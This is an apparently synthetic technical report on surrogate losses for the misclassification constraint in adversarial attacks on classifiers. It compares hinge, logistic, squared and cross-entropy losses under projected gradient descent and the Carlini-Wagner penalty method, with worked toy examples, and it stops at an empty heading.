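# Hinge, logistic and other surrogate losses for the misclassification constraint in adversarial attacks

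## What is a classification constraint, and why can gradient descent not use it directly?

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier assign it to a wrong class. In the standard example, from image recognition, an attacker alters the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the model's output switches from "cat" to "dog". Researchers run such attacks mostly to test how robust a model is. Mathematically, the attack is an optimisation problem with the condition that the model's output on the altered input must be wrong. This condition is called the classification constraint, or misclassification constraint. It either holds or fails, but the gradient methods used to optimise neural networks need a quantity that varies by degrees. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a function with usable gradients, in place of the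 condition.

### Logits, margin and gap

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for an input x, called the logits z_1 ... z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, where the probability of class i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, written argmax_i z_i. This is also the most probable class, because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

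Suppose a toy model with three classes, cat, dog and bird, gives a picture of a cat the logits 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the model predicts "cat". The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 3 − 2 = 1. It is positive whenever the prediction is correct.

The gap, u, measures how far an attack is from success. If the attacker wants any wrong class (an untargeted attack), the gap is the margin, 1. If the attacker wants one particular wrong class t (a targeted attack), the gap is the largest other logit minus the logit of t; for "bird" that is 3 − 0 = 3. Either attack has succeeded once u is below zero. If the attacker moves the logits to 2.4, 2.6 and 0, the untargeted gap becomes −0.2 and the model outputs "dog", but the gap for "bird" is still 2.6.

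The zero-one loss, or misclassification indicator, is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. It depends on the logits only through the sign of the margin. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the two-class scores (t, 0), where the first class is the true one. The zero-one loss is 0 for every positive t, while the margin is t.

### Two attack problems

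Write δ for the change to the input, y for the true class and ‖δ‖ for the size of the change. For images, attackers usually measure size by the ordinary Euclidean length (ℓ2) or by the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smallest-perturbation attack looks for the nearest input that the model gets wrong:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to argmax z(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ in [0, 1]^d

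The fixed-budget attack sets a distance ε in advance and looks for any wrong prediction within it:

maximise 1[argmax z(x + δ) ≠ y] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]^d

Here 1[...] is the misclassification indicator. The targeted versions replace "≠ y" with "= t". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

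Finding the smallest successful perturbation for every test input also solves the second problem at every budget. The robust accuracy at a budget of ε, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, equals the share whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build their evaluation in *Adversarial Frontiers* on this relation. They argue against the common practice of ranking models at a single ε, because two models' curves of robust accuracy against ε can cross. Measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low, because an attack may return a larger perturbation than necessary or miss one that exists. Weak attacks therefore make models look more robust than they are.

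### Projected gradient descent on a flat function

The usual method for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at the original input or at a random point within the budget. For a fixed number of iterations, the attacker computes the gradient of some objective with respect to the input, takes a small step along it, and projects the result back onto the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker usually steps along the sign of the gradient, so that every pixel moves by the same amount, and the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. By 2020 it was the most popular way to test robustness, according to Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation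 of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, published that year.

What happens if the objective is the misclassification indicator itself? Let the toy model read only two pixels, both at 0.5, and let changes of a and b to those pixels give the logits

cat: 3 + 2a − b, dog: 2 − 2a + b, bird: 0

Near the original picture, the gap is u = 1 + 4a − 2b. If neither pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker can reduce the gap to at most 1 − 6ε by lowering the first pixel and raising the second by ε each. So the smallest successful perturbation has size 1/6. No attack exists at ε = 0.1, but one does at ε = 0.2, and it produces the logits 2.4, 2.6 and 0 from above.

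Every picture within 1/6 of the original is still a "cat", so the indicator is 0 at all of them and its gradient at the original is zero. PGD therefore takes a step of length zero, the projection changes nothing because the point is already inside the budget, and PGD returns the original picture however many iterations it runs. A random start rarely helps. At ε = 0.2, the successful pictures fill a triangle in one corner of the allowed square, 1/64 of its area, and the gradient is zero at any other starting point.

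Random guessing works much worse when the input has hundreds of pixels, and it nearly always misses successful perturbations that are close by. In experiments on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found perturbations with an average size of 0.058 that reduced a small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 made it misclassify only 5% of the images.

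The indicator also jumps from 0 to 1 on the line where cat and dog tie, so it has no derivative there, but its flatness elsewhere seems to explain the difficulty better. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the discontinuity of the classification error, while the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) requires only that a replacement not be piecewise constant in the model's scores. Two made-up functions show why flatness matters more. The first smooths the jump into a steep ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 as u falls from 0.01 to 0. This function is continuous, but its slope at u = 1 is still zero, so PGD is as stuck as before. The second is the gap itself, with 5 subtracted wherever it is negative. It has a large jump at the boundary, but it slopes the right way on both sides, so PGD descends through the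 boundary without difficulty. An attack on the original indicator spends its whole search on the plateau and almost never lands exactly on the boundary.

Attackers who cannot compute gradients have the same problem. They can estimate a slope by querying the model at nearby inputs, but for the indicator this estimate is nearly always zero. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) uses such queries to find one perturbation that fools a model on many images, and it replaces the indicator with a logit-based loss for this reason.

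### Rewriting the constraint without approximating it

The plateau comes from the argmax, which discards the size of the differences between logits, and the attacker can put that information back. The model predicts t when z_t is larger than every other logit. That is the same as saying that z_t is larger than the largest of the others, or

(largest logit among the classes other than t) − z_t < 0

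The left side is the targeted gap. In the untargeted case, the prediction is wrong when the largest other logit exceeds z_y, which means the margin is negative. In both cases, the yes-or-no condition on the decision is equivalent to u < 0.

Le and colleagues count a tie as an error, and Carlini and Wagner count u = 0 as a success for the attacker. A program breaks ties by an arbitrary rule, such as picking the class listed first. The choice makes no practical difference, since a slightly larger step breaks the tie.

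Carlini and Wagner started their attack from this rewriting. They called the original constraint "highly non-linear" and looked for functions f of the input such that the model predicts t if and only if f is at most zero. Many functions qualify, and several of them use the gap. Robey and colleagues proved the corresponding statement for the fixed-budget problem. It depends on the largest value of z_j − z_y over every allowed δ and every wrong class j. If that value is positive, class j outscores the true class at x + δ, so x + δ is an adversarial example. If it is not, every rival logit is at or below the true one at every point within the budget, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows in its proof, so no adversarial example exists. The argument makes no assumption about the network, so it covers both deep and linear models.

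Unlike the indicator, the gap has a nonzero slope. In the toy model, its gradient with respect to the two pixels is (4, −2) everywhere near the original picture. Two PGD sign steps of 0.1 lower the first pixel and raise the second, taking the gap from 1 to 0.4 to −0.2. With more classes, the highest-scoring rival class can change during the attack, which puts kinks in the gap. Robey and colleagues avoid these kinks by running a separate attack against each of the K − 1 wrong classes and keeping the best result.

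The equivalence concerns the true minimum of the gap u, which gradient descent on a deep network may not find. A search can stop at a local minimum where u is still positive even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. Rewriting the constraint removes the plateau that the argmax created, but the shape of the network's own function can still make the gap hard to minimize.

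Sign conventions differ between papers. Croce and Hein maximise the largest wrong logit minus the true one, which is −u, and Robey and colleagues call the same kind of difference the "negative margin". In this report, the attacker always minimises an increasing function of the gap, and the defender, who trains the model's weights, always minimises a decreasing function of the margin. Mądry and colleagues use a single loss L, which the attacker maximises over δ and the defender minimises over the weights. This fits the convention when L decreases with the margin, because maximising L is then the same as minimising −L, which increases with the margin.

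### The attacks of 2013

Attacks on classifiers began long before attacks on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to work on spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear, so an attacker could see from the weights which words counted most towards "spam" and misspell them, and which words counted against it and add them. Attackers could not read the weights of nonlinear classifiers this way, and for a while those classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector.

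*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) considers a detector that computes a score g(x) and labels a file legitimate when g(x) is negative. A malicious file is therefore misclassified exactly when g(x) < 0. The attack minimises g(x) itself, so misclassification is no longer a separate constraint. It uses gradient descent within a maximum distance of the original file and projects back whenever a step leaves the allowed region, which is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD). The descent continues after g turns negative, because a defender could defeat a barely successful file by shifting the threshold slightly. The descent sometimes stalled in flat regions of g far from any real data, so the paper adds a term that draws the search towards known legitimate files.

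Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the closest image that a network would assign to a chosen label. They considered this targeted smallest-perturbation problem too hard to solve exactly, so they replaced the classification constraint with a continuous loss for the chosen label. They minimised c‖δ‖ plus this loss, keeping the pixels between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest positive constant c whose solution received that label. With a convex loss, this would give the exact nearest image. Neural networks are not convex, so the method gave only an approximation, but it produced a visually indistinguishable adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

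## Which functions can replace the misclassification indicator, and how do their shapes differ?

Most of the functions that attackers substitute for the misclassification indicator come from classifier training, where the same difficulty arises. Ideally, training would minimise the number of errors on the training examples, which is the zero-one loss. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this problem is NP-hard even for linear prediction rules (no known algorithm solves every case quickly), and that the stochastic gradient method fails on it entirely. Trainers therefore minimise a function of the margin m that is large when m is negative and small when m is well above zero.

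An attacker can reuse any such function by treating the target class t as the correct one. The margin of t is −u, so the attacker replaces m in the training loss with −u. The same substitution works in an untargeted attack.

### Seven losses for training and for attack

| Loss | Training form | Attack form |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − m)² | (1 + u)² |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | max(0, u)² |
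| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | max(0, u) |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(1 + e^u) |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^u |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | 1/(1 + e^(−u)) |
| Ramp | min(2, max(0, 1 − m)) | min(2, max(0, u)) |

All logarithms are natural. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, link the hinge loss to the support vector machine, the exponential loss to the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, and the logistic loss to logistic regression. According to *Supervised Classification* (2017), the squared loss with a linear model gives the classifier that Ronald Fisher introduced.

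The attack forms of the hinge, squared hinge and ramp drop the 1, which moves the corner to the decision boundary. In training, the 1 creates a buffer, so that a correct prediction with a margin of 0.5 still has a positive loss, but an attack doesn't need this buffer to succeed. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) lists the hinge without the buffer separately, as the perceptron loss.

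Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, built the ramp by subtracting one hinge from another. In attack form, the ramp above is max(0, u) − max(0, u − 2). Beyond a gap of 2, the second hinge cancels the growth of the first, so the loss stays at 2, though other ceilings are possible.

The next table gives the value of each attack loss at five gaps, with its slope in brackets. The first row is the function the attacker would minimise if gradients didn't matter. It equals 1 while the attack is failing and 0 once it has succeeded.

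| Loss | u = −5 | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failing | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (jump) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Squared | 16 (−8) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 4 (4) | 36 (12) |
| Squared hinge | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 25 (10) |
| Hinge | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (corner) | 1 (1) | 5 (1) |
| Logistic | 0.007 (0.007) | 0.313 (0.269) | 0.693 (0.5) | 1.313 (0.731) | 5.007 (0.993) |
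| Exponential | 0.007 (0.007) | 0.368 (0.368) | 1 (1) | 2.718 (2.718) | 148.4 (148.4) |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 (0.007) | 0.269 (0.197) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.731 (0.197) | 0.993 (0.007) |
| Ramp | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (corner) | 1 (1) | 2 (0) |

### Convexity, smoothness and growth

A function of one variable is convex if its slope never falls as the variable increases. The first five losses are convex. The sigmoid's slope rises to 0.25 at the boundary and then falls, and the ramp's slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so neither is convex. Ciampiconi and colleagues mistakenly label the ramp convex.

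When a linear model is trained with a convex loss, the average loss is convex in the model's weights, so every local minimum is a global one. An attacker on a deep network has no such guarantee, because the gap is not convex in the input. Convexity still helps the attacker because, if a convex loss slopes upwards at the boundary, its slope cannot shrink as the gap grows, so an input far from success still produces a gradient. The ramp is flat at large gaps, so an input that starts at a gap of 5 produces no gradient, and the search stalls as it does with the indicator.

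The same flatness can be an advantage in training. *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine* groups the ramp and the sigmoid under "robust but non-convex" losses. An example that the model gets badly wrong may be mislabeled, and under a ramp it stops influencing the fit. Collobert and colleagues compared the two losses on a data set with 32,562 training examples and found a test error of 15.1% with the hinge and 15.0% with the ramp. The number of support vectors, the training examples that the fitted classifier depends on, fell from 11,347 with the hinge to 4,588 with the ramp.

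The losses differ in smoothness. The hinge has one corner, at the boundary, and the ramp has two. The squared hinge has a continuous slope, but its curvature jumps from 0 to 2 at the boundary. The logistic, exponential, sigmoid and squared losses have derivatives of every order. An upper bound on a loss's curvature limits how long a gradient step can safely be. *Data Sampling Strategies in Stochastic Algorithms for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2018) gives bounds of 1/4 for the logistic loss and 1 for half the squared loss. The curvature of the exponential loss equals its value, so it has no upper bound.

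In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) compare guarantees for convex problems, where the bound on the error remaining after T steps shrinks like 1/T for a smooth loss and like 1/√T for the hinge. They also show that a loss can be straight near the boundary without having a corner. Their loss is a line of slope −1 for margins m between −1 and 1, with smooth tails that match the line's slope where they meet it. If the tails are built from the logistic loss, the right-hand tail is 2 log(1 + e^(1 − m)), which has slope −1 at m = 1.

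The losses diverge quickly as the attack gets further from success. If the gap doubles from 5 to 10, the hinge and logistic losses roughly double, the squared hinge goes from 25 to 100, and the exponential goes from 148 to about 22,000. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) finds the same ordering in its error bounds for large scores, where the logistic loss behaves like the hinge, the squared losses grow quadratically, and the exponential loss grows exponentially.

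### After the attack has succeeded

The hinge, squared hinge and ramp losses are exactly zero when u is negative, so they supply no gradient there. The logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses still have a gradient, which shrinks like e^u as u decreases. The logistic slope is 0.269 at u = −1 and below 0.01 at u = −5.

The squared loss is smallest at a gap of u = −1 and increases on either side, whereas the constraint only sets a threshold. A gap of −5 easily satisfies the constraint, yet its loss is 16, the same as for a failed attack with a gap of 3. The slope at −5 is −8, so a descent step raises the gap and moves the input back towards the original class. An attack that gradually lowers the gap from a positive value would settle near −1 and rarely encounter this effect. A training set, however, usually contains many examples far on the correct side, and the squared loss pulls all of them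 back.

A two-sided loss can also encourage a larger change than necessary if its target lies beyond the threshold. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) studies a problem closely related to the smallest-perturbation attack, searching for small changes to a person's data that would reverse a model's decision, for example on a loan. The obvious losses are the absolute or squared distance between the model's output probability and the desired label, 1. A probability just above 0.5 already reverses the decision, but these losses keep falling until the probability reaches 1, so they encourage larger changes to the data. The paper replaces them with a hinge on the logit, max(0, 1 − logit) when the desired label is 1. This loss is zero once the logit reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73.

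### From logistic to hinge by lowering a temperature

The logistic and hinge attack losses differ by only 0.007 at gaps of 5 and −5. They differ most at the boundary, where the hinge is 0 and the logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693. A parameter τ > 0, called the temperature, controls this difference:

softplus_τ(u) = τ log(1 + e^(u/τ))

At τ = 1 this is the logistic loss. To see how far it lies above the hinge, take the two sides of the boundary separately. For u ≤ 0 the hinge is zero, so the excess is τ log(1 + e^(u/τ)). For u > 0 the hinge is u, which equals τ log e^(u/τ), and subtracting it gives

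τ log(1 + e^(u/τ)) − τ log e^(u/τ) = τ log(1 + e^(−u/τ))

The softplus exceeds the hinge by τ log(1 + e^(−|u|/τ)), whether u is positive or negative. The exponential is never more than 1, so the excess is positive and at most τ log 2, with equality at u = 0. This bound holds for every u and shrinks to zero with τ, so the softplus approaches the hinge as τ goes to 0. At τ = 0.1, the excess is 0.069 at u = 0 and about 0.000005 at |u| = 1.

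Lowering τ brings the softplus closer to the hinge but increases its maximum curvature. The slope of the softplus is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u/τ)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A lower τ squeezes the change from 0 to 1 into a narrower band, so the maximum curvature, 1/(4τ), rises from 0.25 at τ = 1 to 25 at τ = 0.01. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the same bounds on approximation error and curvature for the training hinge, but its τ is the reciprocal of the temperature, so they appear there as log 2/τ and τ/4. As the temperature falls, the softplus approaches the hinge, which an attack can use, while the sigmoid approaches the indicator itself, including its plateau.

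Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the shape of the logistic loss in the same way as dividing its temperature by that constant. For example, multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the logistic loss becomes log(1 + e^(10u)), where u is the old gap. This is ten times the softplus of u at τ = 0.1. On a model with very large logits, the logistic loss is therefore close to a hinge in shape. Ratio losses such as Croce and Hein's DLR loss remove the dependence on scale by dividing the gap by another difference of logits.

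### Cross-entropy as a logistic loss on a smoothed maximum

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of a class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^(z_y) gives

−log p_y = log Σ_j e^(z_j − z_y) = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j − z_y))

The cross-entropy of class y is log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j − z_y)), where z_j is the logit of class j and the 1 is the term for class y itself. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. In a toy model with logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for bird, the cross-entropy of "cat" is log(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−3)) = 0.349.

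The sum over the rival classes hides a maximum. Define the log-sum-exp of the rivals as s = log Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j). The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times as large. Taking logarithms gives

max_{j≠y} z_j ≤ s ≤ max_{j≠y} z_j + log(K − 1)

so s is a smoothed version of the largest rival logit. For the cat picture, s is 2.127 and the largest rival logit is 2. *Convex Optimization for Binary Classifier Aggregation in Multiclass Problems* (2014) uses the same inequality to show that smoothed losses of this kind converge to the multiclass hinge.

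Substituting s into the cross-entropy gives log(1 + e^(−(z_y − s))). This is the training form of the logistic loss, with the smoothed margin z_y − s in place of the true margin. The smoothed margin is smaller than the true one by at most log(K − 1), and the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. Hence

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ −log p_y ≤ log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(K − 1)

With two classes, log(K − 1) is zero, and cross-entropy equals the logistic loss on the margin. For the cat picture, cross-entropy is 0.349 and the logistic loss is 0.313. With 1,000 classes the difference can reach 6.9, and it can be large even when the prediction is right. If the true class leads 999 tied rivals by 5 logits, the logistic loss is 0.007, but cross-entropy is log(1 + 999e^(−5)), about 2.05, because the rivals together have 87% of the probability.

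Cross-entropy can also take a temperature τ, which gives the function τ log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^((z_j − z_y)/τ)). This is a log-sum-exp over K terms, one of them zero, so it exceeds max(0, −m) by at most τ log K. *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* (2018) starts from a multiclass hinge, smooths it, and obtains cross-entropy by setting τ to 1 and the buffer to zero.

The smoothing spreads the gradient over the rival classes. The true margin depends only on the largest rival logit, so its gradient jumps when a different rival becomes the largest. In *MMA Training*, a method for making classifiers more robust, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found these gradients unstable in practice and replaced the largest rival logit with s. For the cat picture, the gradient of s gives "dog" a weight of 0.88 and "bird" a weight of 0.12. Ding and colleagues also prove that the gradient of cross-entropy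 equals the gradient of s − z_y scaled by the total probability of the wrong classes, which is 0.295 here.

The shape of a cross-entropy attack loss depends on which class's cross-entropy the attacker uses. A targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy of t, which by the inequality above is close to the logistic attack loss log(1 + e^u). An untargeted attack usually maximises the cross-entropy of the true class. With two classes, that means minimising −log(1 + e^(−u)), which also rises with the gap but is concave instead of convex. Its slope is 0.993 at a gap of −5, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The slope is therefore largest after the attack has succeeded, and the gradient can vanish on inputs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

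In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) place cross-entropy in a family that also contains multiclass versions of the exponential and sigmoid losses. Let q = Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j − z_y). Then q is the sum-exponential loss, log(1 + q) is cross-entropy, and q/(1 + q) is 1 − p_y, which they call the mean absolute error loss. With two classes, q is e^(−m), and the three become the exponential, logistic and sigmoid losses. When q is very large, the sum-exponential loss grows in proportion to q, cross-entropy grows roughly as log q, and the mean absolute error loss levels off near 1.

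### Upper bounds on the zero-one loss

A surrogate is an upper bound on the zero-one loss if it is at least 1 wherever the prediction is wrong and at least 0 everywhere else. Its average over a data set is then at least the error rate. For example, if the hinge loss averages 0.1 over the training set, the model misclassifies at most 10% of the training examples.

The training forms of the hinge, squared hinge, squared, exponential and ramp losses are upper bounds on the misclassification indicator without modification, because each is at least 1 at every margin of zero or below. The logistic loss is 0.693 at a margin of zero and reaches 1 only at a margin of −0.54, so it undercounts errors between those margins and is not an upper bound.

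The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) equals log 2 at a margin of zero, so dividing it by log 2 gives log₂(1 + e^(−m)), which equals 1 there. *Supervised Classification* and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) both define the logistic loss this way. The 2019 paper's bound on a classifier's error under attack requires a loss of at least 1 at a margin of zero. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at that point, so it must be doubled to equal 1. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum lies or which way its gradient points. If the attacker adds the loss to a penalty on the size of the perturbation, the constant changes the balance between the two terms, but adjusting the weight c undoes this.

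The same factor works for cross-entropy with any number of classes. When the prediction is wrong or tied, at least one rival has z_j ≥ z_y, so the sum inside the logarithm is at least 2 and the cross-entropy is at least log 2. A targeted attacker who drives the cross-entropy of t below log 2 ≈ 0.693 has therefore succeeded. An attack can also succeed with a cross-entropy above log 2, as the example with 999 tied rivals shows.

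No rescaling turns the attack form of the hinge, max(0, u), into an upper bound on the zero-one loss. It equals 0.01 at a gap of 0.01 and 0.0001 at a gap of 0.0001, so whatever the factor, some failed attack still has a loss below 1. Shifting it to max(0, 1 + u) gives an upper bound and restores the buffer of the training form. Bartlett and colleagues prove that every loss with their form of consistency, the guarantee that minimising the surrogate also minimises the zero-one loss, can be scaled into an upper bound, so the unshifted hinge lacks that guarantee. This is a drawback for a trainer, who relies on the average loss to control the error rate. It matters less to an attacker, who can check from the model's prediction on each candidate input whether u is below zero.

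## When does the choice between hinge, squared and logistic loss change an attack?

In the most common kind of attack, PGD on one image with steps along the sign of the gradient, the hinge, squared hinge and logistic losses produce exactly the same sequence of images until the attack succeeds. The choice of loss starts to matter when the attacker uses another step rule or adds a second term to the objective. The most important such term is the size of the perturbation, which every smallest-perturbation attack tries to minimize.

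### Three losses, one path

By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss φ(u) with respect to the input is φ′(u)∇u. Here ∇u is the gradient of the gap, and φ′(u) is a single number, the slope of the loss. While the attack is unfinished, u is positive, and the gradients are:

- hinge: ∇u
- squared hinge: 2u∇u
- logistic: e^u/(1 + e^u) ∇u

The gradient of each loss is ∇u times a positive number. Taking the sign of every pixel's gradient removes that number, and so does dividing the gradient by its length, as is usual under an ℓ2 budget. The three attacks therefore take the same first step and reach the same image. The gap and its gradient are the same there, so the next step is the same too. Given the same starting point, budget and step-size schedule, all three attacks succeed at the same iteration or all three fail.

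In the toy cat picture, the gap is 1 and its gradient is (4, −2). The loss gradient is (4, −2) for hinge, (8, −4) for squared hinge and (2.92, −1.46) for logistic, so its sign is (1, −1) in every case. The sign is also the same for any other loss whose slope is positive while the attack is failing, including the squared loss (1 + u)², even if the model is nonlinear.

Of the three, only the logistic loss keeps lowering the gap after the attack succeeds. This further decrease doesn't change the measured robust accuracy if the attacker needs only a wrong prediction.

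Many strong attacks meet the conditions. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and noticed that nearly all the top-ranked ones normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the size of the step. Croce and Hein's automatic version of PGD also halves its step when the loss has improved too rarely. This rule depends on how often the loss improves, not by how much, so it halves the step at the same iterations for all three losses.

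The result does not extend to losses that depend on more than the gap. The denominator of the DLR loss also varies with the input, so the gradient of that loss can point in a different direction. With three or more classes, the gradient of cross-entropy combines the gradients of all the rival logits. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a targeted attack, as long as the model gives some other class at least 90% probability, the gradient of the target's cross-entropy is approximately the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the target's. This difference is the gradient of the gap. A targeted cross-entropy attack on a confident model therefore starts on nearly the same path as a hinge attack, but can diverge from it once several classes have substantial probability.

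### What breaks the equality

If an attacker uses the raw gradient, the size of each step depends on φ′(u), so the three losses lower the gap at different speeds. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.015 times the raw gradient at each step on the toy model, with a budget large enough not to limit the attack. The squared length of (4, −2) is 20, so each step lowers the gap by 0.3 times the slope of the loss. With the hinge loss, the gap goes 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, and the attack succeeds at the fourth step. The logistic loss needs six steps. The squared hinge loss multiplies the gap by 0.4 at every step, so the gap never reaches zero.

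With very small steps, attacks using the three losses would still follow the same path through the input space, only at different speeds. With larger steps on a deep network, they reach different points, where the gap has different gradients, so their paths diverge.

Sign steps avoid this, but they move every pixel equally, however much each one matters. In the toy model, equal changes to both pixels reach the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.236, compared with 0.224 for the direct route. Ozbulak and colleagues compared attacks on ImageNet with the total perturbation held equal. The iterative sign attack needed the most iterations, and the loss that Carlini and Wagner use was not much slower than the others.

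Adaptive optimisers such as AdaGrad and Adam scale each pixel's step by its past gradients. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD becomes AdaGrad when accumulated gradients replace the sign function. AdaGrad divides each pixel's current gradient by the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change this ratio, but the slopes of the squared hinge and logistic losses change during the attack, so these losses can still affect the step sizes.

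Two AdaGrad steps on the toy model show the effect. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes each pixel by 0.1 whatever the loss, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.4. The hinge's second step is 0.1/√2, or 0.071 per pixel, which brings the gap to −0.024. The logistic loss's slope has dropped from 0.731 to 0.599, so its second step is 0.063 per pixel and leaves a gap of 0.020. The squared hinge's slope has dropped from 2 to 0.8, which leaves a gap of 0.177. Only the hinge attack has succeeded after two steps. Normalising each gradient before it enters the running sum would remove the difference.

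Rounding can also matter, because a gradient that would keep its sign in exact arithmetic, however small, can become zero on a computer. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that this happens once every element falls below the numerical precision, which they give as 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stops moving. Before the attack succeeds, the hinge's slope is 1 and the logistic slope is between 0.5 and 1, so neither loss causes this problem. The squared hinge's slope becomes tiny only right at the boundary. The risk is greater when the attacker maximises the cross-entropy of the true class, because that slope is tiny on confident predictions.

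When one perturbation has to fool the model on many images, the attacker sums their gradients, and φ′(u) sets the weight of each image in the sum. When the objective for a single image contains a second term, φ′(u) sets the weight of the misclassification gradient relative to that term's gradient.

### Distance plus c times loss

For the smallest-perturbation attack, Carlini and Wagner combined the distance and the constraint into one objective, ‖δ‖ + c·φ(u). This is a penalty method, in which the constant c sets how heavily a remaining gap is penalised. Carlini and Wagner state that for some c > 0 the combined problem has the same solution as the original one, but whether that is true depends on the loss.

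A linear case with one direction of movement shows why. Suppose the gap starts at 2 logits and falls by one logit for each unit that the input moves towards the boundary. After a distance s the gap is 2 − s, so the nearest adversarial example is at s = 2. The attacker minimises

½s² + c·φ(2 − s)

with half the squared distance to keep the derivatives simple. Where the derivative is zero, the slope of the distance term equals c times the slope of the loss, or s = c·φ′(2 − s).

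The hinge has slope 1 on the failing side, so s = c when c is below 2. When c is 2 or more, the objective falls until s = 2 and then rises, because beyond that point the loss is zero and only the distance term is left. The solution is s = min(c, 2), which is exact for every c from 2 upwards.

For the squared hinge, the condition is s = 2c(2 − s), which gives s = 4c/(1 + 2c). This is below 2 by 2/(1 + 2c), a gap that shrinks as c grows but stays positive for every finite c.

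For the logistic loss, the condition is s = c/(1 + e^(s−2)). Setting s = 2 gives 2 = c/2, so the attack lands exactly on the boundary only when c = 4. With a smaller c it stops short, and with a larger c it overshoots by an amount that grows roughly like the logarithm of c.

The table gives the distance the attacker ends up with. The last row adds the two-sided squared loss (1 + u)², for which s = 6c/(1 + 2c).

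| Loss | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Squared hinge | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Logistic | 0.77 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| Squared, (1 + u)² | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 2.99 |

At c = 100, the logistic loss gives a perturbation about two and a half times as long as necessary. The two-sided squared loss also overshoots, but never past 3, where its minimum lies.

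### Exact and inexact penalties

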